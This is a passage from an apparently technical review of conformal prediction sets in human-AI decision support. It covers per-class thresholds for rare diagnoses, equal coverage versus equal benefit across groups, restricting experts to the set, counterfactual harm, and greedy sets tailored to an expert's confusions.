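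No published experiment appears to have shown people miscoverage rates by class. This is a central gap in the evidence, because a doctor needs the class rate to judge how far a diagnosis's absence from the candidate labels rules it out. So far, only calculations support displaying these rates.

The nearest substitute is an experiment that told people about the weak spots of a classifier that names a single label. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or naming birds. Within each task, about 25 people worked alone, about 25 saw the AI's answers, and about 25 saw both the answers and warnings about the AI's weak spots. Each warning gave either the AI's accuracy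 on a type of case it handled poorly or how often it confused two particular classes, such as two species of woodpecker.

The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that everyone encountered the same error rates. Of the 30 cases, the AI was right on 95% of one set of 20, 40% of a set of five, and 20% of another set of five. The warnings appeared only in the two sets of five. Participants in both AI groups were told that the AI was 90% accurate overall, but its accuracy on the 30 cases was 73%.

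People with warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone on reviews (95% interval: 6 to 22 points) and on birds (95% interval: 0 to 16 points), but not on satellite images. On birds, they also beat the AI. But their overall accuracy was never significantly higher than that of people who saw the AI's answers without warnings, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the warnings. The clearest benefit was on the woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and adding warnings removed that harm.

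The results for fake reviews were more discouraging. There were only two possible answers, so people who reversed the AI's answer whenever the warning put its accuracy at 20% would have been right 80% of the time. They could have worked this out from the warning alone, but Cabrera and colleagues found no significant improvement on either group of cases where the AI was weak. They suggest that the warnings didn't make clear whether to override the AI. Lay people also have few clues for spotting a fake review, whereas they can tell two woodpeckers apart by looking again. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

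A warning about class miscoverage is also harder to use. The warning in this experiment concerned the answer on the screen, whereas a doctor who reads that the sets miss 17% of melanomas has to apply that figure to a diagnosis that isn't on the screen and combine it with how common melanoma is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) varied the model itself. When the model was balanced across classes, participants moved from relying mainly on themselves towards combining their own judgement with the AI's advice or relying on the AI. Repairing the model's weak classes may therefore change people's behaviour more reliably than warning them about those classes.

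### A separate threshold for each class

The simplest fix is to run conformal prediction separately for each class. The melanoma threshold comes only from melanomas among the calibration cases, the mole threshold only from moles, and so on. For a new lesion, the software compares each label's score with that label's threshold. If the classifier tends to give true melanomas low probabilities, the melanoma threshold will be looser. The software might include melanoma at a probability of .08, but mole only at .30. Each class then has the chosen coverage, provided that its new cases are exchangeable with its calibration cases.

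How much a coverage guarantee for one class enlarges the label sets depends on how many calibration cases that class has. With 19 melanomas and a 95% target, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, which is the largest, because (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19. With 18 melanomas, 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there is no 19th score. Coverage can then be guaranteed only by putting melanoma in every set. The minimum number of cases needed to avoid this is 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

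A label that appears in every set has a miscoverage rate of zero but gives the doctor no information. Having the minimum of 19 melanomas doesn't solve this problem, because a single badly scored one sets the threshold. One odd photograph or wrong label among the calibration cases can therefore put melanoma in nearly every set. There is also about a one in seven chance that the real coverage for melanoma is below 90%.

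#### Compromises for rare classes

The plant photographs show how expensive the full guarantee can be. At a target of 90%, *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* reports these results for Pl@ntNet-300K:

| Method | Average set length | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all species | 1.57 | 421 of 1,081 |
| One threshold per species | 780 | 0 |
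| Probability divided by how common the species is | 2.57 | 180 |

With a single threshold for all species, the sets are short and include the correct species nine times in ten, because most photographs show common species. But nearly two in five species are missing from at least half of the sets for their photographs. With a separate threshold for each species, the average set lists almost three quarters of all species.

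The method in the last row keeps a single threshold but changes the score. It divides the classifier's probability for a label by the share of training cases with that label. Suppose 90% of training lesions are moles and 2% are melanomas, and the classifier gives a new lesion a probability of 0.85 for mole and 0.10 for melanoma. The adjusted values are 0.94 for mole and 5 for melanoma, so melanoma enters the set first. The overall coverage guarantee still holds because conformal prediction works with any score.

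The researchers prove that, if the probabilities are correct, this rule gives the highest possible *macro-coverage* for a given average set length. Macro-coverage is the plain average of the classes' coverage rates, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the earlier invented example with miscoverage rates of 2%, 20% and 80%, ordinary coverage is 95% but macro-coverage is only 66%. Macro-coverage can still be high when a few classes are badly covered, as with the 180 species.

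A variant gives extra weight to classes considered more important. In a test on the 33 threatened species in the plant collection, larger weights raised coverage for those species, made the sets slightly larger, and had no visible effect on coverage of the other species. A hospital could weight melanoma in the same way.

Another compromise takes a weighted average of the class's own threshold and the common one. Putting 99% of the weight on the class threshold cut the average set from 780 species to 7.6, and from 7,430 to 55.8 in the iNaturalist collection. A species with too few calibration cases has a threshold score of 1, which includes it in the set whatever its probability. If the common threshold were .70, the weighted average would be .997, and the species would need a probability of at least .003. This excludes most species because classifiers give most of them a probability very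 close to zero. But the method guarantees only 80% overall coverage when the target is 90%, although actual coverage stayed close to 90% in the tests.

Clustered conformal prediction groups classes with similar score distributions and calibrates one threshold for each group. It does little for the rarest classes, which have too few cases for the method to assign them to a group and so receive the threshold calibrated on all classes.

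The researchers simulated how these sets might affect decisions by the expert verifier and the random guesser described earlier, and by people who verify in some cases and guess in the rest. Separate thresholds worked well only for people who verified most of the time. The single threshold worked well for every mixture. Dividing by how common the species is worked about as well, and it raised accuracy on the worst-served species while slightly lowering it on the best-served. Even these results overstate how well long sets work, because the simulated verifier finds the right species in a list of 780 as easily as in a list of three.

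#### A skin classifier at a new hospital

A class can also lose coverage because the photographs change. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, calibrated four image-and-text models on one collection of skin photographs and tested them on two others, taken with different equipment and from different patients. With one model and a recent conformal method, coverage on the first new collection was 96.4% overall but 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can turn cancerous. The sets listed 5.95 of the seven diagnoses on average, and a random choice of that many would have included actinic keratosis 85% of the time, so the model's sets did worse than chance for this class.

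The class with the lowest coverage varied from model to model, and rarity in the original collection did not reliably predict which class it would be. Akhtar and Tanveer's method therefore identifies classes with poor coverage on validation cases. It then uses separate calibration cases to compute a threshold for each of these classes, and applies that threshold wherever it is more lenient than the ordinary one. Separate cases are needed because a class may have poor coverage in the validation sample by chance, and the same unrepresentative cases would otherwise set its threshold.

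Coverage for actinic keratosis rose to 97.0%, but the average set grew to 6.27 of the seven diagnoses. The system also deferred 20% of the photographs, which the coverage figure excludes. On the second new collection, the sets averaged 4.99 of five diagnoses across the four models, and the system still deferred 32% of cases. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that thresholds cannot restore distinctions the model doesn't make. No doctor took part in the study, but a doctor could learn little from a set that omits, on average, fewer than one of the seven diagnoses. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to the new hospitals, so the 97% is only what the researchers observed there.

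### Sets that help some groups more than others

The same technique can equalise coverage between groups of people, such as younger and older patients, by setting a separate threshold for each group. Researchers call this *Mondrian* conformal prediction, and many have treated equal coverage as the standard of fairness for candidate sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* tested how these sets affect the accuracy of the people who use them.

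The researchers recruited 600 lay people through Prolific, 200 for each of three tasks:

- name the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second (20 labels; four groups by the apparent age of the person pictured)
- name the occupation described in a short biography (10 labels; women and men)
- name the emotion in a recording of an actor's voice (8 labels; women and men)

In each task, 50 participants had no help and 50 saw each of three kinds of set. All the sets were built from the same classifier with a target coverage of 90%. The ordinary conformal sets used one threshold for everyone, and the equal-coverage sets used one for each group. The third kind also varied in length, but the researchers chose its threshold to fix the average length. Participants saw the stated coverage, could choose any label and learned the correct answer after each of 50 test questions. The researchers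 preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

They used odds ratios to measure how much the sets helped. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio is the odds with sets divided by the odds without them. For someone who is right 60% of the time without sets, an odds ratio of 1.37 means being right 67% of the time with them, and 0.91 means 58%. The estimates adjust for question difficulty.

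| Group | Fixed average length | Ordinary | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, younger | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs, middle | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Photographs, older | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Photographs, age unknown | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Biographies, women | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies, men | 1.42 | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Recordings, women | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Recordings, men | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.12 |

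The sets usually helped, but more with some groups than others. In the photograph task, the classifier was most accurate on younger people, and participants' answers about younger people also improved the most. With ordinary sets, plain accuracy improved 3.2 points more for the most-helped age group than for the least-helped, and equal coverage widened that gap to 6.3 points. With the recordings, ordinary sets helped about equally for women's and men's voices, but equal coverage removed most of the benefit for men's voices.

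#### Why equal coverage widened the gap

Suppose a classifier is better at recognising occupations from photographs of younger people than of older people. With one threshold, sets for younger people contain the right label more than 90% of the time, and sets for older people contain it less than 90% of the time. To equalise the rates, the software has to add labels to the sets for older people and remove some from the sets for younger people. Since people choose better from short sets, especially one-label sets, they improve most on the photographs of younger people, where the classifier was already strong.

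The sets changed as this explanation predicts. The table gives the largest difference between groups in coverage and in average set length. The last column is the odds ratio of the most-helped group divided by that of the least-helped group, so 1 means all groups were helped equally.

| Task and sets | Coverage gap (points) | Length gap (labels) | Inequality of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, fixed average | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
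| Photographs, ordinary | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, equal coverage | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, fixed average | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Biographies, ordinary | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies, equal coverage | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Recordings, fixed average | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| Recordings, ordinary | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Recordings, equal coverage | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

In every task, equal coverage widened the gap in set length between groups and made the help less equal than it was with ordinary sets. The biography task fits the length explanation poorly, because the sets with a fixed average length were almost exactly as long for women as for men, yet the help was as unequal as with equal coverage. Either something besides length mattered there, or the estimates are too noisy to rank the methods.

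The results are noisy. The falls in accuracy for older people and people of unknown age were not statistically significant, and the researchers didn't test whether the inequality figures differed between kinds of set. If equalising coverage made no difference, the results of all three tasks would still go the same way by chance one time in four, and in the direction the researchers had predicted one time in eight. With four age groups, noise will also push the ratio of the largest odds ratio to the smallest above 1 even if the sets help every group equally. The trial is good evidence that equal coverage doesn't ensure equal help, but weaker evidence that it generally makes help less equal.

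*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that included two of the same researchers, replaced the participants with language models. It used the same three tasks, added a fourth on predicting income, and compared five ways of building sets. On all three original tasks, equal-coverage sets again helped groups less equally than ordinary sets did, but the size of the inequality differed greatly from the human results. For recordings, the inequality with equal-coverage sets was 28% among people and 79% among the models. On all four tasks, methods with smaller length gaps tended to help groups more equally, while methods with smaller coverage gaps tended to help them less equally. This supports the earlier pattern, though a language model may not find long lists tiring or confusing as a person does.

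Liu and colleagues recommend grouping labels of similar difficulty and giving each group its own threshold, which applies to everyone regardless of age or gender. Using two label groups instead of a single threshold narrowed the length gap between women and men on both tasks where they varied the number of groups. The method resembles the clustering that helps with rare classes, so one change to the thresholds might both help with rare classes and narrow the gap.

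### Equal coverage or equal benefit

Equal coverage is practical because a hospital can arrange it before anyone uses the software and check it from labelled cases alone. It also makes the stated rate accurate for every group, which it was not with the ordinary sets in the photograph task. A set that omits the right diagnosis causes a particular harm if the doctor stops looking, as the radiologists given lists of five seemed to do.

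The strength of this case depends on the user. With equal coverage, an expert verifier would be equally accurate in every group. The lay participants were far from being expert verifiers, and the disparate impact study included no experts. If cardiologists can check each candidate against the recording, longer sets for difficult patients may not hinder them much, and a hospital that relied on the lay results could draw the wrong conclusion.

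The argument for judging a system by human accuracy is that patients are affected by the diagnosis they receive, while coverage measures only whether the list contained the correct one. The disparate impact study recommends equalising set length or the share of one-label sets across groups, because both tracked people's improvement better than coverage did. But set length is also an indirect measure, and a system can equalise it by giving everyone long, useless sets.

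Averages over groups can mislead as well. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, show that two groups with equal overall coverage can have unequal coverage within each occupation, and that the overall difference in average set length can be the opposite of the difference within each occupation. Suppose sets for teachers average 1.5 labels for women and 1.4 for men, and sets for surgeons average 3.2 and 3.0. Women have longer sets in both occupations. But if 80% of the women and 20% of the men are teachers, the overall averages are 1.8 labels for women and 2.7 for men. Lengthening women's sets to equalise the overall averages would widen the difference within each occupation. Gao and colleagues propose adjusting the scores within occupations while keeping the coverage guarantee for each gender.

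Measuring human accuracy directly avoids these substitutes, but the choice of measure matters. The disparate impact study compares how much accuracy improves for each group. If accuracy rises from 60% to 70% for one group of patients and from 80% to 82% for another, the inequality is eight points by this measure, even though the gap between the groups has narrowed from 20 points to 12. A system that helped nobody would show no inequality. Overall accuracy also counts a missed melanoma the same as a mislabelled mole. A hospital would learn more by comparing its doctors' accuracy with and without the sets for each diagnosis and patient group, although the rarest diagnoses would again have too few cases for reliable estimates.

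All of these experiments with candidate sets let people choose a label outside the set. If people must choose from the set, they can't correct it when it omits the true label, so each group's accuracy can't exceed its coverage, which makes the case for equal coverage much stronger.

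## Requiring the expert to choose from the set

Under restricted choice, a doctor who sees "mole or keratosis" has to pick one of the two, even if they are sure that the lesion is a melanoma. Straitouri and colleagues proposed this rule because they doubt that people can tell when to trust a classifier. Their argument has four steps:

1. Classifiers are more accurate on some cases than on others, so people who are free to ignore the advice need to know when to follow it.
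2. Researchers have tried to help by showing people confidence scores, explanations and better-calibrated models, but nobody has found a way to reliably prevent misplaced trust.
3. People who may only choose from the set don't have to make this judgement.
4. Their accuracy then depends on how often the set contains the true label and how often they find it there. The designer can trade one against the other by changing the coverage.

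As a formula,

**accuracy under restricted choice = coverage × accuracy when the set contains the true label**

Higher coverage raises the first factor but makes the sets longer, which usually lowers the second. Straitouri and colleagues therefore choose the coverage that makes people most accurate, instead of fixing it at a conventional figure such as 90%. One possible setting lists every label, so people work as they would alone. If the designer can find the best setting, people will therefore be at least as accurate with the sets as without them.

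The second step is open to doubt. In the free-choice trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose labels outside the sets about as often as the sets omitted the correct label, though they were shown the coverage rate and got feedback after every answer.

### A choice model built from past mistakes

To find the best coverage, the designer has to predict how people will choose from sets they have never seen. Straitouri and colleagues start from a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the expert, working alone, gives each label to cases of each true class. They then assume that removing some labels doesn't change the expert's relative preference among the rest. When the set contains the true label,

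**chance of choosing it = expert's usual rate for the true label ÷ sum of the expert's usual rates for all labels in the set**

This is a *multinomial logit model*, a standard tool for predicting which of several options people choose. Suppose a doctor working alone labels 70% of melanomas as melanoma, 25% as mole and 5% as keratosis.

| Labels in the set | Accuracy on melanomas when the set includes melanoma | Coverage needed to match the doctor alone |
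|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, mole, keratosis | 70% | – |
| Melanoma, keratosis | 70/75 = 93% | 75% |
| Melanoma, mole | 70/95 = 74% | 95% |

The last column assumes that the software omits melanoma equally often whether or not the doctor would have recognised it. On that assumption, restriction raises accuracy if the miscoverage rate is below the share of the doctor's earlier answers that went to the removed label (25% for "mole", 5% for "keratosis"). At 90% coverage, removing "mole" raises accuracy to 84%, while removing "keratosis" lowers it to 66%. Both sets have two labels, so which label the software removes matters more than how many remain.

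The break-even coverage for restriction changes if the sets' misses are related to the doctor's own mistakes. It is lower if the sets mostly omit melanoma when the doctor would have missed it anyway, and higher if the classifier tends to fail on melanomas that the doctor recognises.

The assumption about relative preferences can easily fail. A doctor who calls a melanoma a mole because it looks harmless may switch to keratosis, the other harmless diagnosis, when the set excludes "mole". If all the 25% moved to keratosis, accuracy would stay at 70%. If half did and the rest followed the model, accuracy would be about 82% instead of 93%. Straitouri and colleagues simulated experts who broke the assumption to varying degrees. In the extreme version, removing wrong labels helped only when it left just the true label. Even these experts benefited from accurate classifiers, because many sets contained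 just the true label.

With *m* calibration cases, there are only *m* possible thresholds. The method uses the choice model to predict the expert's accuracy at each one, averaged over a separate sample of labelled cases, and picks the threshold with the highest predicted accuracy. The formal guarantee is loose even if the choice model is right. With 1,200 cases and 95% confidence, it only ensures that accuracy at the chosen threshold is within about 13 percentage points of accuracy at the best one. In the simulations, however, the chosen threshold was very close to the best.

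In one of these simulations, with ten labels, an expert and a classifier that were each right 70% of the time reached 87% together. The best coverage depended on the expert, and more accurate experts did best with longer sets. Another test used everyday photographs that lay people had sorted into ten categories. A simulated average annotator was right 94.7% of the time alone and about 99% of the time with each of three classifiers, whose own accuracy ranged from 92.8% to 96.4%. Nobody used the system in either test. In the photograph test, the choice model that selected the coverage also generated the annotator's answers, so the test couldn't show whether real people choose that way.

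### Restricted and free choice with real people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, ran the missing test with 2,751 people recruited through Prolific, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs. The participants were lay people naming ordinary things, though the paper calls them experts. The photographs were distorted by visual noise, and each belonged to one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

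Under restricted choice, participants could pick only from the labels in the set. Under free choice, the instructions encouraged them to pick from the set, but they could select "Other" and then pick any label. If a set was empty, participants could pick any label in both versions. The researchers collected answers for every set the classifier could produce for each photograph, so they could work out people's accuracy at every possible coverage.

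People were more accurate under restricted choice at every competitive coverage level. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot accuracy under each rule as a curve and don't list the values. The curves met only at very low coverage, because most sets were then empty and everyone was choosing freely.

To explain the result, the researchers compared how often people gave two kinds of answer under free choice: right answers when the set omitted the right label, and wrong answers when the set contained it. The right answers were less common. This comparison is too favourable to restriction, because some of the wrong answers were labels from the set, which restricted choice would also have allowed. It should count only the wrong answers that people chose from outside the set.

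Even a few such mistakes can outweigh the benefit of letting people choose outside the set, because far more sets contain the true label than omit it. At 95% coverage, 950 of every 1,000 sets contain it. Suppose people choose a label outside the set in 38 of those cases (4%), and would have been right in 30 of them if they had stayed inside. To make up for this, they would have to find the right label in 30 of the 50 cases where the set omits it. The classifier got those cases badly wrong, and people may find many of them hard too.

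The free-choice group might have done better if, like Cresswell's participants, they had been told the coverage rate and given feedback. A fuller test of restriction would provide both to each group.

Researchers can also use the answers to check the choice model. De Toni and colleagues found that the model tends to overestimate how accurate people are with the sets, although the accuracy it predicts rises and falls with coverage as their actual accuracy does. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that choosing the coverage from people's answers gave higher accuracy than choosing it with the model.

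#### How nested sets speed up the search

Testing every coverage level on people would require many answers. The study had 120 possible levels, one for each calibration photograph, and a person's answer at one level would normally give no information about the other 119. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez learn about other levels from each answer because conformal sets are *nested*, meaning that raising the coverage can add labels to a set but never removes any. They also assume *counterfactual monotonicity*, which means that someone who picks the true label from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it, and someone who fails to pick it from a set that contains it would also fail with any larger set.

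Suppose a classifier is given a photograph of a bear and ranks the label "cat" first, "bear" second and "dog" third. A middle coverage level then produces the set "cat, bear or dog".

- If the person picks bear, the result for every lower level follows. They would have been right with "cat or bear" and wrong with "cat" alone.
- If the person picks dog, the result for every higher level follows, because they would also have been wrong with a longer list. They would have been wrong with "cat" alone too, so only "cat or bear" remains open.

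If the middle level had instead produced the set "cat", which omits the true label, the person would also have been wrong at every lower level. The method always tests the middle of the levels not yet settled, so each answer settles at least half of them. About seven answers, each from a new photograph, therefore give one result for all 120 levels. The method repeats this and drops a level once its accuracy is clearly below another level's.

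Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez measure how many fewer correct answers people give during the search than if they had used the best level from the start. The bound on this loss grows with the square root of the number of levels in an ordinary search, but only with the square root of the logarithm of that number with nested sets.

Counterfactual monotonicity can't be tested directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. The study tested a weaker assumption, *interventional monotonicity*, which says that people are on average at least as accurate with a smaller set if it still contains the true label. This held except on photographs so easy that people were nearly always right. The researchers also scrambled the recorded answers to violate this assumption on every photograph. Accuracy at the level chosen by their best search method was still only 3.8% lower than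 at the best level.

### Counterfactual harm

In the melanoma example, a set that removes "mole" and has 90% coverage raises the doctor's accuracy from 70% to 84%. But the sets omit melanoma in 10 of every 100 cases, and the doctor would have recognised it in seven of those, so seven patients get a wrong diagnosis because of the system. Another 21 get a correct diagnosis because of it, so accuracy still rises by 14 points.

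*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines *counterfactual harm* as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong with the system. Its method for estimating this harm needs only records of people working alone and the sets the system would have shown them, so researchers don't have to observe the same person in both situations or expose anyone to harm.

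For the 100 melanomas, the records would look like this:

| | Set includes melanoma | Set omits melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 63 | 7 |
| Doctor wrong alone | 27 | 3 |

The seven cases in the upper right are certain harm, since the correct label isn't in the set and the doctor can't choose it. The 63 cases in the upper left are uncertain, because a doctor who would have been right alone might still pick a wrong label from the set. Under counterfactual monotonicity, a shorter list that contains the correct label never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so the rate of harm is exactly 7%.

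Under the weaker assumption, the harm could be greater. Working alone, the doctor makes 27 mistakes in the cases where the set includes melanoma. The assumption implies that they would make at most 27 with the set. In the worst case, the set would correct all of those 27 mistakes and cause 27 new ones among the other patients. The rate of harm therefore lies between 7% and 34%.

The researchers acknowledge that the gap between the two limits is often large. The upper limit can be far above the actual harm. For example, software that listed every label would change nothing and so do no harm, but the upper limit would still be 30%, the doctor's own error rate. In practice, a useful guarantee about harm depends on the stronger assumption, which nobody can check. The researchers advise caution about relying on that assumption when the stakes are high.

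#### Setting a limit on harm

With the stronger assumption, a designer can choose a maximum rate of harm and find the smallest sets that stay within it. For each threshold, the method counts the harmful cases in the records, adds one as a safety margin, and divides by the number of records plus one. It accepts the threshold if the result is within the limit. With 1,000 records and a limit of 1%, it allows up to nine harmful cases. With 120 records and the same limit, it allows none, so a small sample leads to larger sets than necessary. The limit holds on average over possible samples of records, like the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction.

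The researchers tested the method on the same kind of distorted photographs, using 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone and sets from five classifiers. Every system that removed any labels caused some harm. On the most distorted photographs, where people alone were right 77% of the time, raising accuracy conflicted with limiting harm: the systems that made people most accurate exceeded a harm limit of 1%. There was almost no such conflict on the two easier versions, where people alone were right 86% and 90% of the time. These comparisons used accuracies from the choice model, but the actual answers from the study with 2,751 people showed the same conflict on the harder photographs.

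The researchers show this trade-off in graphs, and simulations by De Toni and colleagues on the same photographs help estimate its size. On the harder version, the simple conformal sets that made simulated people most accurate raised their accuracy from 77.1% to 91.9% and omitted the true label 3.8% of the time. If these omissions were unrelated to people's own mistakes, the rate of harm would be about 2.9%. The rate would be lower if the sets tended to omit the true label on photographs that people also found hard. At the easiest level, the best sets omitted the true label 2.3% of the time.

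Whether a hospital should accept such a trade depends on how it weighs mistakes it causes against mistakes it fails to prevent. A 1% limit can leave more patients with a wrong diagnosis in total. But patients and doctors have reason to object more strongly to an error when the doctor knew the right answer, which favours a limit. Medicine's principle of "first, do no harm", which the researchers cite, reflects that view. Their measure counts every error equally, and an average limit could allow much more harm to one group of patients than to another.

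### Responsibility, agency and overrides

Restricted choice also makes it unclear who is responsible for an error. If the set omits melanoma and the doctor would have diagnosed it, the doctor has to sign a diagnosis they believe is wrong. The hospital can't fairly blame them, and the software's designers can answer that they only promised an average miscoverage rate. Free choice avoids this because the doctor can always give a diagnosis outside the set.

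When the set contains only one label, a doctor who must choose from it has no choice. The requirement therefore automates the decision while keeping the doctor's name on it. An accurate classifier may produce one-label sets in a large share of cases.

The loss of agency can also reduce accuracy. A doctor may know something that the classifier doesn't, such as a biopsy result, but under restricted choice can't select a diagnosis that the set omits, even with conclusive evidence for it. The photograph study couldn't measure this effect, because participants had no information about each case beyond a picture that the classifier had also seen. Its result in favour of restriction therefore comes from a task in which freedom to disagree had relatively little benefit.

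Straitouri and colleagues reply in their original paper that professionals already use systems that restrict their choices. Pilots, for example, fly planes whose automatic systems block certain actions in normal operation. The researchers add that experts should still be able to switch off such a system in extreme circumstances.

The comparison with aviation is limited because a system that stops a pilot from stalling the plane is meant to block only dangerous actions, whereas a conformal set with 95% coverage blocks the right answer in one case in twenty by design. Letting the doctor override the set also brings back the judgement that the restriction was supposed to remove, because the doctor has to decide when a case is extreme enough to justify an override.

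Still, an override need not work like free choice. The "Other" option in the photograph study was available on every question and took participants almost no effort to use. A hospital could require a written reason or a second opinion, so that doctors would choose a label outside the set only when they had strong evidence. An override improves accuracy if, in the cases where doctors use it, their own answer is right more often than the one they would have picked from the set. The study doesn't show whether an override that took more effort would improve accuracy, because it compared only a complete ban with an easy override.

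### Sets that suit a particular expert

Tuning the coverage changes how many labels a conformal set contains but not the order in which they enter it. The classifier's probabilities determine that order, but the melanoma example showed that an expert may benefit most when the set leaves out a label they often confuse with the right one. De Toni and colleagues therefore asked which set would make a given expert most accurate.

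They give an example with three labels, here called A, B and C, whose true probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert can't recognise A at all and picks each label a third of the time when A is right. When B is right, the expert says B 60% of the time and A 40%. When C is right, the expert says C 60% of the time and A 40%. The choice model then gives these results:

| Set | Expert's accuracy |
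|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

The best set leaves out A, the most probable label. Without A, the expert never confuses B with C and gets all of those cases right, which outweighs getting every A case wrong. Conformal prediction can't produce this set, because it adds labels in order of probability. Working alone, the expert would have recognised a third of the A cases, so the best set causes harm in about 13% of cases of this kind.

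#### Why finding the best set is hard

With three labels, a computer can check every possible set. With 16 labels there are 65,535 sets, and with 50 there are about a million billion. De Toni and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning no known method solves every instance in time that grows moderately with the number of labels, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof turns a known hard problem, finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, into this one. Each person stands for a label, all labels are equally probable, and the expert confuses two labels unless the corresponding people know each other. A set of labels that the expert never confuses is then a group of people who all know each other, and the best set is the largest such group. The researchers also proved that no fast method can guarantee a reasonable approximation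 in every case, unless a class of problems that computer scientists consider hard turns out to be easy.

These results describe the worst case. Real experts' confusions may be much simpler than an arbitrary network, and if so, a quick method may do well.

#### The greedy algorithm

De Toni and colleagues propose one such method. It estimates the expert's accuracy with a set by taking each label in the set, multiplying the classifier's probability for it by the chance that the expert would choose it if it were right, and adding up the results. It then searches as follows:

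1. Rank the labels by the classifier's probability.
2. Consider only the top label, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. In each round, start with an empty set and repeatedly add whichever label gives the highest estimated accuracy, until all the labels in that round are in the set.
3. Keep the best set found at any point in any round.

Suppose a lesion has a probability of .50 of being a mole, .30 of being a melanoma and .20 of being a keratosis, according to the classifier. The doctor always recognises keratoses but can only guess between moles and melanomas. In the first round, the algorithm estimates that the doctor would be 50% accurate if the set contained only mole. In the second, adding melanoma lowers the estimate to 40%. In the third, the algorithm starts with mole again but can now add keratosis, which raises the estimate to 70%. Adding melanoma as well lowers it to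 60%. The algorithm therefore returns mole and keratosis, while the best conformal set contains all three diagnoses and has an estimated accuracy of 60%.

Every round ends with a set that conformal prediction could also have produced from the same ranking, so the algorithm's choice is at least as good as any of those sets, according to its own estimate. But it doesn't always find the best set, because it can never leave out the classifier's first choice. The first label it adds is always the most probable one, since a set with one label has an estimated accuracy equal to that label's probability. In the example with A, B and C, it returns all three labels, which gives an accuracy of 49%, the same as conformal prediction.

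The lesion example also shows the danger of maximising accuracy alone. The algorithm removes melanoma from the set because the doctor can't tell it from a mole, even though the classifier gives it a 30% chance. A doctor who must choose from the set then can't diagnose it. Before using such sets, a hospital would need to include how harmful each kind of mistake is in the estimate.

#### Gains in simulations

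De Toni and colleagues tested the algorithm on photographs with four levels of distortion. They simulated every expert with the choice model, using confusion rates from real people who had labelled the photographs on their own.

| Distortion | Person alone | Classifier | Best conformal sets | Greedy algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Second | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
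| Third | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| Highest | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

The gains over conformal sets were small, from 0 to 1.4 points, but they were larger on artificial data with many labels and a weak expert. With a classifier that was right 70% of the time and a simulated expert who was right 38% of the time, the greedy algorithm reached 78.2% accuracy with ten labels, compared with 73.4% for the best conformal sets. With 50 labels, the figures were 81.8% and 72.7%. The greedy algorithm did as well as checking every possible set in the tests where the researchers did both, so cases like the one with A, B and C must have had little effect.

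As the lesion example suggests, greedy sets in one artificial task contained both the true label and the expert's most common wrong answer two to three times less often than conformal sets did, although the greedy sets were larger overall.

The researchers gave conformal prediction an advantage by using whichever coverage worked best on the test cases. They gave the greedy algorithm a more important advantage by supplying the exact rule by which the simulated experts chose. Real people are less accurate with sets than that rule predicts, and a gain of half a point could disappear if a doctor responds differently when a familiar wrong answer is missing. The algorithm also needs enough records of each doctor's past mistakes, or it has to treat all doctors as making the same ones.

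### Several experts and sequences of decisions

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) extends restricted choice from one expert to several, each of whom must choose from the set. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends it from labelling a single case to making a series of decisions in which later ones depend on earlier ones.

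In the experiment, 1,600 people recruited through Prolific each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire on a map of 100 tiles. At every step, the player chose one burning tile to extinguish, and the fire could then spread to other tiles. An AI agent trained on the game scored each burning tile, and the player could choose only tiles whose score was within a certain margin of the best score. The player had to follow the AI when the margin was zero, and got no help from it when the margin was wide enough to allow every burning tile.

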